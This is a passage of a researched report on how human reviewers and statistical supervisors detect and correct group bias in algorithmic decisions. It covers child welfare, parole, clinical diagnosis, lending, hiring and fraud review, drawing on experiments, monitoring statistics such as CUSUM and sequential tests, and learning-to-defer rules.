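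Staff were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high, which they showed little sign of spotting except in the top range. This matters for bias because a family with an inflated score faces an investigation it should have avoided. A loan applicant wrongly rated as risky is in a similar position, so the Allegheny result is less reassuring about loans and fraud checks than it first appears.

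The study found no significant change in racial disparities after the county introduced the tool. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) instead examined what would have happened if the county had followed the score automatically. After the county sent them corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

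| Who or what decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap | Disparity ratio, black to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 1.18 |
| Staff, using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 1.16 |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 1.36 |

Staff kept the score from widening the disparity but did little to reduce the disparity that already existed. The gap in their decisions was almost 11 points smaller than the score alone would have produced, but less than one point smaller than in their earlier decisions.

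The hypothetical policy is also rather artificial. It would mean investigating every child whom the tool rates as high-risk, or 58 per cent of all the children, while staff investigated fewer than half. A stricter threshold might have given a different gap. It is also unclear whether the smaller gap came with any loss of accuracy. The score alone was right more often than staff in the original data (51.0 against 46.5 per cent) but less often in the corrected data (48.4 against 50.4 per cent). Stapleton and colleagues sensibly decline to say which is more accurate.

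An interview suggests how staff narrowed the racial gap. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a GroupLens blog post about the research, describes a worker who looked at the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant to the child's present situation. If black parents are more likely to have an old conviction, ignoring old convictions reduces the gap even when the worker isn't thinking about race.

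### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies compare reports that may have differed in other ways. By contrast, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, with 4,681 children over 17 months. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and had to agree on whether to investigate. For a random half of the households, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would go into foster care within two years. The score summarised the family's history and left out the new allegation. Staff knew this, and Grimon and Mills think it helped because the team could see what it still had to judge.

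The teams investigated about as many families with the score as without it, but they chose the families better. Children in the households with a score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, which narrowly missed significance at the usual 5 per cent level. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, and that fall was significant.

When the score was available, the teams' notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff from having to piece together the family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation. The teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so the benefit did not come from obeying the score. Nearly all of it came from complicated reports, such as those where the notes recorded some uncertainty.

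Among children with below-average risk scores, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate black children than other children when they didn't have the score, but about equally likely when they did. However, only 170 black children took part, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Differences in later harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by half or more, but none of those changes was statistically significant.

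The trial tested what a score adds to human judgement. It could not test how the software would perform without human judgement, because the law did not allow the county to let the software decide alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that investigating the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores would have increased investigations of Hispanic and low-income children without a matching reduction in harm. The estimate is plausible but, like the Allegheny figure, it describes a policy that nobody has tried.

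### Showing reviewers the AI's bias

Few lenders or employers can give a reviewer as much independent information as a hotline call provides. An easier option is to tell the reviewer how the software is biased and let her correct for it. Daish and colleagues tested this with 48 Americans with no expertise in parole. Each participant decided whether to grant parole to invented candidates under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart. The chart showed how strongly the AI was biased for or against an ethnic group and which details in the file contributed to the bias.

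The recommendations and charts were simulated. The researchers made the AI right exactly half the time and generated the bias figures at random. They also gave black and white candidates, and men and women, identical criminal histories, so that any gap would come from the participants.

They then measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between groups.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Average accuracy gap, men and women | Average accuracy gap, black and white candidates | Gap expected by chance |
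|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 24 points | 27 points | 27 points |
| With AI | 16 | 17 points | 17 points | 19 points |
| With AI and bias chart | 32 | 11 points | 11 points | 14 points |

The apparent improvement in fairness is about what one would expect from the larger number of decisions alone, although Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. The last column shows the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60 per cent of the time, as participants were in every condition. Someone who judges eight candidates sees only four men and four women, so one extra mistake about a woman opens a gap of 25 points. With 32 candidates, the same mistake opens a gap of about 6 points. Gaps caused by chance could not cancel out across participants because the researchers ignored the direction of each gap.

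Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and judged that the different numbers of decisions would not significantly affect the results, but this is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. A fair test would give people the same number of decisions in each condition.

Other results are consistent with this. Participants agreed with the AI 59 per cent of the time without the chart and 57 per cent with it. The difference was not significant, so there is little sign that the chart changed how they used the advice. They also found the version with the chart harder to use. When asked which group the bias harmed, participants answered correctly 60 per cent of the time.

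Telling people about bias appeared to help in Daish and colleagues' study but not in the experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, where professionals relied on a discriminatory model as much as on a fair one. The two results may not conflict, because the first may be an artefact and the Commission's experiment had no unwarned group for comparison.

If the charts worked, the incentives might explain the difference. Daish and colleagues' AI was no better than chance, so participants lost nothing by ignoring it, whereas the Commission's participants could earn more by following the discriminatory model. A lender's staff are usually more like the Commission's participants, because a biased model is often still useful. A warning that also told staff what to do, such as to disregard career gaps, might be easier to act on than a chart.

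Explanations of single predictions have not worked much better. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study, led by Sarah Jabbour, of 457 American clinicians. Systematically biased AI predictions reduced their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had used did little to help.

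### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Some evidence suggests that reviewers defer less to an AI when they write down their own opinion first, which gives them something to compare with the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that both lay people and doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The researchers had not expected the effect to be so clear among experienced clinicians.

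Judging first seems to be less useful for noticing that a system has gone wrong. In Schlicker and colleagues' study of heart-sound recordings, half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the failing AI's answer. This group was no more likely than the others to mention afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 33 per cent of those who had judged first said they had noticed a change, compared with 42 per cent of the others, a difference of only two people.

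Participants who judged first also became less confident in their unaided answers as the AI got worse, even though those answers were as good as before. They may have taken their growing disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were wrong. The study did not test whether judging first helps people notice bias against one group.

Another reason to ask people to judge first is that it leaves a record. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of research on thyroid scans, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then examining changes that made the decision worse as well as those that corrected it. The review did not test this method, but it would suit lenders well.

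Suppose a loan officer reviews 200 applicants from each of two groups and, before seeing the AI's scores, would approve 100 in each. After seeing the scores, she changes 10 refusals to approvals in each group, but she also changes 10 approvals to refusals in group A and 25 in group B. She ends up approving 100 people from group A and 85 from group B. From the final decisions alone, the lender cannot tell whether the gap began with her or with the software. If it also has her first decisions on record, it can see that the gap appeared after she saw the scores, and it can check the 25 files to find out why.

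Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer works only if the officer has thought the case through. An officer who is short of time may enter a quick guess because she knows the AI's answer is coming. Judging first also does nothing about her own prejudices, which would already be present in her first decision.

### Training, planted errors and feedback

People trained in how AI fails can still be misled by its mistakes. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The course, Bihorac explains, covered how to evaluate AI's answers. Each doctor worked through six written cases with AI advice available. Half had sound advice throughout and scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning. The other half, whose advice contained planted errors in three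 of the cases, scored 73.3 per cent. In one case, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by citing a test result that was not in the file.

Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much the course helped. Doctors without training might have done even worse. The errors also had nothing to do with sex or race. A course that teaches people to recognise invented facts may not help them with a refusal based on true facts but an unfair rule.

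An organisation that plants test files can also use them to check its reviewers for group bias. It can plant pairs of files that have the same unjustified refusal and differ only in the applicant's sex. It should give the two files to different reviewers, or to the same reviewer several weeks apart. If reviewers reverse the refusal in 70 of 100 men's files and 50 of 100 women's, the difference comes from the reviewers.

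Qazi and colleagues did not test whether planted errors also keep reviewers alert. Reviewers who expect planted errors might check more carefully, but they might also learn to recognise the planted files and check the rest less carefully. Obvious errors would make this more likely, so the planted errors should resemble the software's real mistakes.

A different problem with feedback is that reviewers usually learn the outcomes of only some of their decisions. Jobindex recruiters hear nothing about suitable women they never contacted, and a loan officer hears only about the people she approved. This feedback could make her stricter without making her fairer. Grimon and Mills avoided the problem by using hospital records, which also covered the children whom the teams had decided not to investigate. A lender could try to learn how the people it refused have repaid other lenders.

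A reviewer could also receive figures on her own overrides. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, proposes monitoring how often clinicians disagree with the AI, recording their reasons and checking periodically how well they work without it. The figures would be useful against bias only if they were broken down by group.

However, monthly figures would often be misleading. Suppose a reviewer sees 40 refusals from each group every month and has a 30 per cent chance of reversing each one. In about four months out of ten, the groups' reversal rates will differ by at least ten percentage points by chance alone. She might then start correcting for a bias she doesn't have. Figures for a whole year, or for a team, would be safer.

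### Information, time and freedom to search

The reviewers who did best had a source of information apart from the AI. In Allegheny County they had the call and the original records, in Colorado the new allegation, and at Jobindex the rest of the CV database. Daish and colleagues' participants had only a short profile and a recommendation, so even when clearly warned about bias, they had no way to work out the right answer. Independent information is not enough on its own, though. The Greek teachers had it and still only half corrected the harsh marks.

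Having more time probably makes review fairer, but the evidence for this is weaker. The fairness of Jobindex's lists varied a good deal from month to month. Kaya and Bogers suspect this was partly because managers tell recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, but they did not test this. In Colorado, the score helped most with reports that the teams discussed for at least 15 minutes, but those were probably the difficult ones, so the longer discussion may not have been the reason. Working as a group may also have helped. Larger teams had bigger gains in fairness on some measures, although the county did not assign team sizes at random.

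Freedom to search is easy to overlook because many review systems don't allow it. A recruiter who can only accept or reject the names on a list cannot add a woman the software left out, so she can raise the share of women she contacts only by rejecting more men. Similarly, a loan officer who sees only proposed refusals cannot compare them with similar applicants the software approved.

All of this costs money. A case reviewer who handles 40 files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If her employer wants her to phone every applicant for ten minutes before confirming a refusal, she will get through about 22 files a day.

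## Supervising a running system through its statistics

Suppose a lender decides 10,000 applications a week, 1,000 of them from a minority, and its software refuses 15 per cent of the minority applicants and 10 per cent of everyone else. Reviewing the 1,050 refusals case by case would take five or six people, even if each of them got through 40 files a day. One supervisor can cover all 10,000 decisions by comparing the groups' refusal rates. The gap of five percentage points means 50 extra refusals of minority applicants every week until somebody notices and corrects it.

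### From the log to the remedy

The work has six steps:

1. The software logs every decision with its date, score, threshold and model version, and any later change by staff.
2. A separate team attaches each applicant's group, so that nobody who decides cases sees it.
3. For a chosen period, the *window*, a program computes each group's refusal rate, the disparity ratio and a confidence interval (roughly, the range of true ratios that fit the data).
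4. An alarm goes off when the figures pass a level that the lender set in advance.
5. The supervisor investigates whether the gap is real and what causes it.
6. She pauses the system, changes a threshold, has the model retrained or reopens past cases.

For a ratio of two refusal rates, the usual 95 per cent interval is

$$\frac{r_B}{r_A} \times \exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-r_B}{n_B r_B}+\frac{1-r_A}{n_A r_A}}\right)$$

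where each *r* is a group's refusal rate and each *n* its number of applicants. This lender's ratio for one week is 1.5, with an interval from 1.28 to 1.76. A lender with 400 applications a week might refuse 6 of 40 minority applicants and 36 of 360 others. Its ratio is also 1.5, but the interval runs from 0.67 to 3.34, so the true ratio could be 1 or even favour the minority. By Singh and colleagues' formula, this lender needs a window of about 11 weeks.

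Averages over long windows are slow to reflect a change. If a five-point gap opens suddenly, a 12-week average shows a gap of only 0.4 points after the first week, and an average over the lender's whole history, say two years, shows 0.05 points.

The alarm level has to account for both the size of the gap and the uncertainty. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Amazon's monitoring service, SageMaker Clarify, recomputes bias measures for each window and raises an alert when the confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. If the lender allowed ratios from 0.80 to 1.25, its first week would set off the alarm. Such tools are still unusual. Two well-known open-source fairness toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, evaluate a model only at a single point in time, according to the same paper.

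*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a publicly available tool that plots such figures as decisions arrive and marks each breach of the alarm level with a red bar. Baumeister and colleagues tried it on the Google Play Store's content-moderation records for December 2025. Software handled over 90 per cent of decisions about Italian and English content all month. For German, the share often fell below 80 per cent but came close to 100 at weekends. They suspect a shortage of moderators fluent in some languages, and the weekend pattern would fit staff who work from Monday to Friday. The figures do not show which decisions were wrong, so they do not establish that Google treated German speakers worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues more generally that a supervisor needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones.

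An investigation should therefore start with ordinary explanations. A branch may have changed how it records applicants' groups, or an advertising campaign may have brought in people who do not qualify. The supervisor can then split the figures by branch, product and model version to find where the gap begins. Case reviewers can be asked to read a sample of those files and rerun some with one detail changed.

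Her options depend on her powers, and most of them are expensive. If she pauses the software, 10,000 applications a week go to staff, which takes 50 people reviewing 40 files a day each. Pausing only the refusals takes five or six. A new threshold or a retrained model helps future applicants but not those the lender has already refused. After ten weeks, the lender has refused 1,500 minority applicants, 500 more than it would have at the majority's rate. It cannot tell from the statistics which 500, so it has to reopen all 1,500 files.

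Some researchers would let software make the correction. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, describe "enforcers", also called shields, which overwrite some decisions to keep a fairness measure within a target range. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) develops the same idea. A shield acts at once, which no supervisor can do, but it doesn't remove the cause of the gap, and a simple one might approve an applicant only because the running average was low when that application arrived.

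### Fifty-two looks a year

A supervisor who tests for a gap every week will sometimes find one by chance. At the usual 5 per cent level, a perfectly even-handed system sets off a false alarm in one week out of twenty. If the weekly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 0.93.$$

She should expect two or three false alarms a year, or about 13 if she tests five separate comparisons each week. Overlapping windows make the tests dependent, so false alarms come less often but last longer.

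The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Each weekly test then has a false-alarm risk of about 0.1 per cent, and the risk for the whole year stays below 5 per cent. For the large lender, the weekly gap has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is the typical variation due to chance. The uncorrected test raises an alarm at a gap of about 2 points, and the corrected one at 3.3. A five-point gap is still easy to detect, but a one-point gap could go unnoticed for more than a year.

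A CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") is better at finding small gaps that persist. It adds up the weekly gaps after subtracting an allowance:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + g_t - k)$$

Here *g* is the week's gap, *k* is the allowance and *S* is the running total, which cannot fall below zero. With an allowance of half a point, weekly gaps of 1.5, 0.8 and 1.9 points bring the total to 1.0, 1.3 and then 2.7. If the alarm level is 5, these three weeks don't trigger it, but a few more like them will. A second total tracks gaps in the other direction in the same way.

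| Alarm rule for the large lender | False alarms if there is no gap | Average time to notice a 1-point gap | Average time to notice a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly test at 5% | One in 20 weeks | 6 weeks | 1 week |
| Weekly test, corrected for 52 looks | One in 20 years | 75 weeks | 1 week |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.5, alarm at 5 | One in 9 years | 10 weeks | 2 weeks |

A one-point gap leads to ten extra refusals of minority applicants each week, so the choice between the last two rules could change the total by about 650. *KAISEN* (2026) applies a CUSUM to gaps in error rates between groups of patients and reports both the false-alarm rate and the detection delay, which anyone choosing an alarm level needs to consider together. It found little earlier work of this kind on clinical AI and describes its own study as an initial probe.

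Other methods let the supervisor check as often as she likes. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that take less than a millisecond to update an interval estimate of the gap after each decision. If a monitor is *pointwise sound*, its interval has, say, a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value at any one check. If it is *uniformly sound*, there is a 95 per cent chance that its intervals contain the true value at every check, however many she makes, so the intervals are wider. Cano and colleagues explain that a pointwise sound monitor that runs for ever will almost surely be wrong at least once. A supervisor who checks daily and acts on the first bad figure therefore needs a uniformly sound monitor.

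*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) describes one way to get such a guarantee. A sceptic bets against the system's fairness as results come in, and concludes that it is unfair once her money reaches a set amount. In a simple version for the lender, she starts with £1 and pairs each minority applicant with a majority one. Whenever the lender refuses exactly one of the two, she bets a fifth of her money, at even odds, that it was the minority applicant. If both groups face the same refusal rate, she has no advantage, so her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in twenty. If the lender refuses 15 per cent of minority applicants and 10 per cent of majority ones, she reaches £20 after about 550 pairs on average, or a little over half a week.

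This bettor does much worse if the gap opens late. After a year of betting against a fair lender, she has lost almost everything and would need about eight months of the five-point gap to win it back. A CUSUM avoids this problem because its total cannot fall below zero, and a bettor could avoid it by starting afresh every month.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) notes that researchers have used these sequential methods to monitor fairness, but its own monitor checks whether a model's risk scores still separate good loans from bad ones. It takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests only which loans defaulted, so a recession that raises defaults across the board doesn't trigger it. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) covers an auditor who cannot see the live decisions but can send test cases to the model, and who wants to reach a verdict with as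 few cases as possible. Such an audit would miss any bias that staff add after the model produces its output.

All these methods rely on assumptions about how the system behaves. Cano and colleagues show that no monitor can guarantee a system's long-run fairness if the system might change in any way at any time, because a record that looks fair so far could come from either a system that will stay fair or one that is about to become unfair.

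### Missing, late and thin data

A supervisor cannot compare outcomes across groups without knowing who belongs to which group. In *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), He, Baranowska and colleagues worked on this problem with InfoJobs, a Spanish job site. They explain that EU data-protection law generally prohibits companies from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation without a person's free consent, and that a job applicant can hardly feel free to refuse an employer. The EU's AI Act allows the use of such data to detect bias during development, but they find no equivalent permission for monitoring a live system. They also describe such monitoring as already mandatory, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that the EU has since postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to 2 December 2027.

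He and colleagues propose that applicants give the information to an independent third party after they learn the result. A program then splits each answer into two numbers. If an applicant's group has the code 3, the program might pick the random number 58, send 61 to the employer and −58 to the third party, and delete the original. Neither number alone reveals the applicant's group, but the two organisations' computers can together calculate group totals without revealing any individual's group.

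InfoJobs ran the calculations on 1,778,532 applications from the first half of 2024, which took about 46 minutes. It used only the age and gender that candidates had volunteered, and acted as the third party itself. The trial therefore showed that the calculations work at scale, but not that applicants would tell an outside body their ethnicity or religion.

Letting applicants choose whether to state their ethnicity can also hide a gap in refusal rates. Suppose 1,000 minority applicants apply to the lender in a week, and 850 get a loan and 150 are refused. If half of those approved state their ethnicity but only a quarter of those refused do, the apparent refusal rate is 8 per cent instead of 15, which is below the majority's 10. Asking after the decision protects applicants from pressure but makes this distortion more likely. He et al. acknowledge that nobody yet knows how the decision affects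 people's willingness to answer.

The alternative is to infer the group from a name or address, as Kaya and Bogers did for gender. That worked well in Denmark, but inference is riskier when a group is small and its names are less distinctive. Suppose a method classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly. It labels 2,600 of the lender's applicants as minority, but 1,800 of them belong to the majority. Because the majority is refused less often, the measured gap shrinks from five points to 1.4. The lender would also be keeping guesses about people's ethnicity, which they never agreed to and may find offensive.

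A lender may also have to wait years to learn who repaid. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) notes that the delay can differ between groups and that, in the worst case, outcomes for the smallest group take longest to arrive. If the lender knows the outcomes of 80 per cent of its majority loans but only 40 per cent of its minority loans, the ratio of minority to majority loans in the usable data is half what it is among all loans, which further weakens the data on a group that already had little. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that estimating fairness without known outcomes is very hard, and in some respects provably impossible. Until the outcomes arrive, the supervisor can compare refusal rates between groups but not rates of wrongful refusal.

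Employers have a similar difficulty, since comparing qualified applicants requires knowing who was qualified. InfoJobs could not have people label every candidate. He and colleagues suggest that a matching algorithm's scores could stand in for qualifications, but warn that this could build bias into the definition of "qualified". If the algorithm underrates women, it will count some qualified women as unqualified, and rejecting them will look correct.

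A minimum group size can hide small groups from the people overseeing a system. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) tested a monitoring service on US income data with a rule that ignored any group of fewer than 500 people. The rule removed two racial groups, of 311 and 271 people, and the largest reported gap fell from 33.0 to 28.8 percentage points. The paper treats this as the correct removal of noise. But a rate based on 271 people has a margin of error of about six points at most, which is small enough to reveal a large gap. Showing the group with its margin of error would be better than leaving it out.

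Splitting hiring data by job offer and group leaves small samples. The InfoJobs data contained about 211 applications per job offer, so a group that makes up a tenth of applicants would have about 21 per offer. Pooling all the offers gives larger samples but can hide the fact that different employers favour different groups. He and colleagues therefore recommend two averages, one that gives large employers more weight and one that counts every employer equally.

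### Who has to act, and what they need to see

An alarm is useful only if a specific person has to respond to it. InfoJobs' dashboard covers single job offers, job titles, companies and the whole site, but the company could not immediately use it for automatic alerts because nobody could settle on legally and practically suitable thresholds. He and colleagues report that computing the measures was easier than getting developers, sales staff and clients to interpret them correctly. Their caution about thresholds is reasonable, since EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. An employer could still set a threshold at which someone must investigate, without treating reaching it as proof of discrimination.

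Gaube and colleagues work through an invented example in which software scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. It first transcribes the applicant's answers. Poor sound leads to errors in the transcript, more so for people whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. The overseers have separate goals for single applicants and for groups:

| Overseer | Goal | What the overseer checks | Power |
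|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Decide whether the score is usable for this applicant | Sound quality, transcription errors, accent | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Technician | Check that the software works properly across groups | Shifts in scores between groups, fairness measures | Warn the others, or stop the software |
| Compliance officer | Decide whether a reported problem is a fairness issue | Reports from the other two | Stop the software and propose a remedy |

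The division suits this fault well because the manager can hear that a recording is bad and the technician can see that scores for non-native speakers have dropped. The example is weaker on intervention, because it lets all three decide for themselves whether to act. A rule that the technician must investigate within two working days of an alarm, and must stop the software if the cause remains unknown after ten, would be harder to ignore. The manager's warning tool may also be less useful than it sounds, because it would have to estimate transcription errors. Measuring them requires a correct transcript, which a new applicant's interview does not have.

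People who are used to reviewing individual cases may find it hard to stop when they oversee a system. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with marking experience to oversee an AI that had graded 82 test answers. They had 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking every answer, then realised they could not finish and found the work frustrating. One said the familiar layout had brought back old marking habits.

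The participants then designed screens that would have helped. They wanted to sort and filter answers, for instance to find students just below the pass mark. Other ideas were to show the AI's average certainty for each exercise, the distribution of marks, and the effect of any correction on the overall results. Two of the four groups left out the "accept" button for single answers because it led them to approve everything one by one. A lender could similarly show the supervisor rates and trends first, and files only once she has chosen a pattern to investigate. However, these were paper designs, and nobody tested whether they would help people catch more errors, let alone group bias.

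The later field study *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors read logs of an AI assistant's conversations with students and gave feedback on at least five a week. A filter made the work more interesting, and sharing examples with other tutors gave them a sense of community. But they remained unsure whether their feedback changed anything, and the researchers used it to update the assistant only once. The researchers conclude that a better interface cannot fix this if overseers never learn what their interventions achieved. A supervisor who reports a gap should therefore see the same figures again after the repair.

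No published study appears to have measured whether supervisors who watch group statistics reduce bias. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) finds that most research on oversight is either conceptual or consists of controlled experiments on checking outputs. The case for supervision therefore rests on statistical evidence that a supervisor could detect a gap and on the assumption that she would then act. A company with many branches could test this by giving supervisors at a random half of them group figures and the power to pause refusals, then comparing the gaps in the two halves a year later.

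Delay harms applicants even when everyone does their job. If the large lender takes one week to notice its five-point gap, three to find the cause and four to retrain the model, it refuses 400 extra minority applicants over those eight weeks. Sending all refusals to case reviewers from the day of the alarm could spare many of these applicants, provided the reviewers overturn the right refusals.

### When AI agents take many linked steps

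AI agents plan and carry out a series of actions with little human direction. A hiring agent might search for candidates, summarise their CVs, rank them, write to the best and book interviews. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) points out that fairness at each stage does not guarantee fairness overall. If women pass each of these five steps at 0.95 times the rate of men, every step satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, which fails it. The supervisor therefore needs a log of each candidate's progress from the search to the interview.

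Approving every step is rarely practical. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can review them, and that users who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention. The 17 software developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did part of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits and working out a plan. An employer could likewise let a hiring agent search and summarise freely, but require a person's approval before it rejects anyone.

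*Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) warns that bias from one agent can spread or grow in later steps, and proposes "guard agents" that check intermediate results. In its invented example, a guard flags a ranking that puts a man above a better-qualified candidate, and a recruiter chooses the better-qualified one. The guard checks one ranking at a time, so the supervisor would still have to compare how many women and men get through the whole process.

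## Deciding which cases reach a person

A company that processes card payments cannot have a person approve each one, but it may not want software to make every decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes how online merchants divide the work. Software decides most of the thousands of purchases each day, and fraud analysts review a small share, perhaps 5 per cent. At 10,000 payments a day, that is 500 payments to review, enough work for 12 or 13 analysts who each handle 40.

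The analysts are in the loop for the 500 payments that raise alerts, while the other 9,500 have at most a supervisor watching the totals. The deferral rule chooses which payments the analysts review, so it can treat groups unequally before any analyst opens a file.

Like the benefits office's referrals, these delay customers whose payments the software would have approved, but they also give a second look to customers whose payments it would have blocked. Suppose the rule refers 5 per cent of payments from each of two groups, and the software would have blocked most of group A's referred payments and approved most of group B's. Although the referral rates are equal, group A gets most of the second looks and group B gets most of the delays. A supervisor should count the two kinds of referral separately.

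### Three rules

The company can send analysts the payments with the highest fraud scores, those the model is least sure about, or those an analyst is likely to judge better than the model would. The last approach is called *learning to defer*. Suppose the software blocks any payment with an estimated chance of fraud above 50 per cent, and an analyst has time to review one of these four payments.

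| Estimated chance of fraud | Chance that the model decides wrongly | Chance that the analyst decides wrongly | Rule that sends this payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3% | 2% | Riskiest first |
| 55% | 45% | 45% | Least certain first |
| 30% | 30% | 5% | Learning to defer |
| 2% | 2% | 4% | None |

When analysts review the payments a model scores as riskiest, the model's mistakes cause delays. If the model overestimates fraud among customers with foreign addresses, those customers wait more often, even if the analysts eventually clear all their payments.

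Sending the least certain payments requires a measure of uncertainty. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, use entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the model's estimated probability. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when *p* is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the rule refers every case with a probability between about 32 and 68 per cent. Fraud is rare, so few payments score much above that range, and most of the payments the model is least certain about are also among the riskiest.

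A model tends to be less certain about groups with few or patchy records. Sargeant and colleagues explain that in lending, applicants from these groups therefore go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. They argue that under the UK's Equality Act 2010 this could be indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. The lender could defend the rule as a proportionate way to reduce errors, but it would have to explain why a less harmful option, such as recalibrating the model, would not be enough.

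Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show staff every prediction and mark the uncertain ones with a yellow flag. That may suit a lender whose staff decide every application, but it does not help with the 9,500 payments that no analyst opens. They acknowledge that staff may misuse the flag, and cite research in which most lenders' overrides were no better than random or favoured people who already had an advantage.

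### Learning where people do better

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer as an improvement on sending uncertain cases. Their method trains the model and the deferral rule together to minimise the errors of the whole system. Written as a cost, the objective is

$$L = \sum_i \Big[(1-s_i)\,\ell(Y_i, M_i) + s_i\big(\ell(Y_i, D_i) + \gamma\big)\Big] + \alpha R$$

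For each case *i*, *Y* is the correct answer, *M* is the model's prediction and *D* is the reviewer's decision. The switch *s* is 0 if the model decides the case and 1 if the case goes to the reviewer. The function ℓ measures how bad an error is, and γ is a fixed penalty for using the reviewer's time. The loss is therefore the model's error on each case the model decides, and the reviewer's error plus γ on each case the reviewer decides.

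If γ is 0.10 and ℓ is the chance of a mistake, the payment with a 30 per cent chance of fraud carries a loss of 0.30 if the model keeps it and 0.15 if the model passes it on, so it goes to the analyst. The payment at 55 per cent stays with the model, because passing it on would raise the loss from 0.45 to 0.55. If the reviewer were equally reliable on every case, only the model's error would affect the choice. Madras and colleagues prove that their method is then equivalent to the older one, which applies a fixed penalty for passing on a case and doesn't consider who receives it.

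The last term, *R*, measures unfairness, and α sets how much it counts:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|FPR_a - FPR_b| + |FNR_a - FNR_b|\big)$$

This measure averages the gaps between two groups in false-positive and false-negative rates. It covers the final decisions, whether the model or the reviewer made them, so a reviewer's bias can widen the gaps when she receives cases from the group she treats worse.

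Suppose two groups, A and B, each make 100 honest payments that look doubtful. The model would wrongly block 20 from each group, while the analyst would wrongly block 10 from group A and 30 from group B.

| Who decides | Wrongly blocked (A / B) | Total mistakes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst for both groups | 10 / 30 | 40 | 20 points |
| Model for both groups | 20 / 20 | 40 | None |
| Analyst for A, model for B | 10 / 20 | 30 | 10 points |

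If using the analyst's time carries no penalty, a system that only minimises mistakes sends group A's cases to her and leaves group B's to the model. It avoids her bias without a fairness term because the bias causes mistakes. If a fairness term adds a penalty equal to more than one mistake for each percentage point of gap between the groups, the best option is to leave both groups to the model, although this blocks ten more honest customers in group A and helps nobody in group B. Either way, nobody in group B gets human review, not even a customer with a good explanation that the model cannot use.

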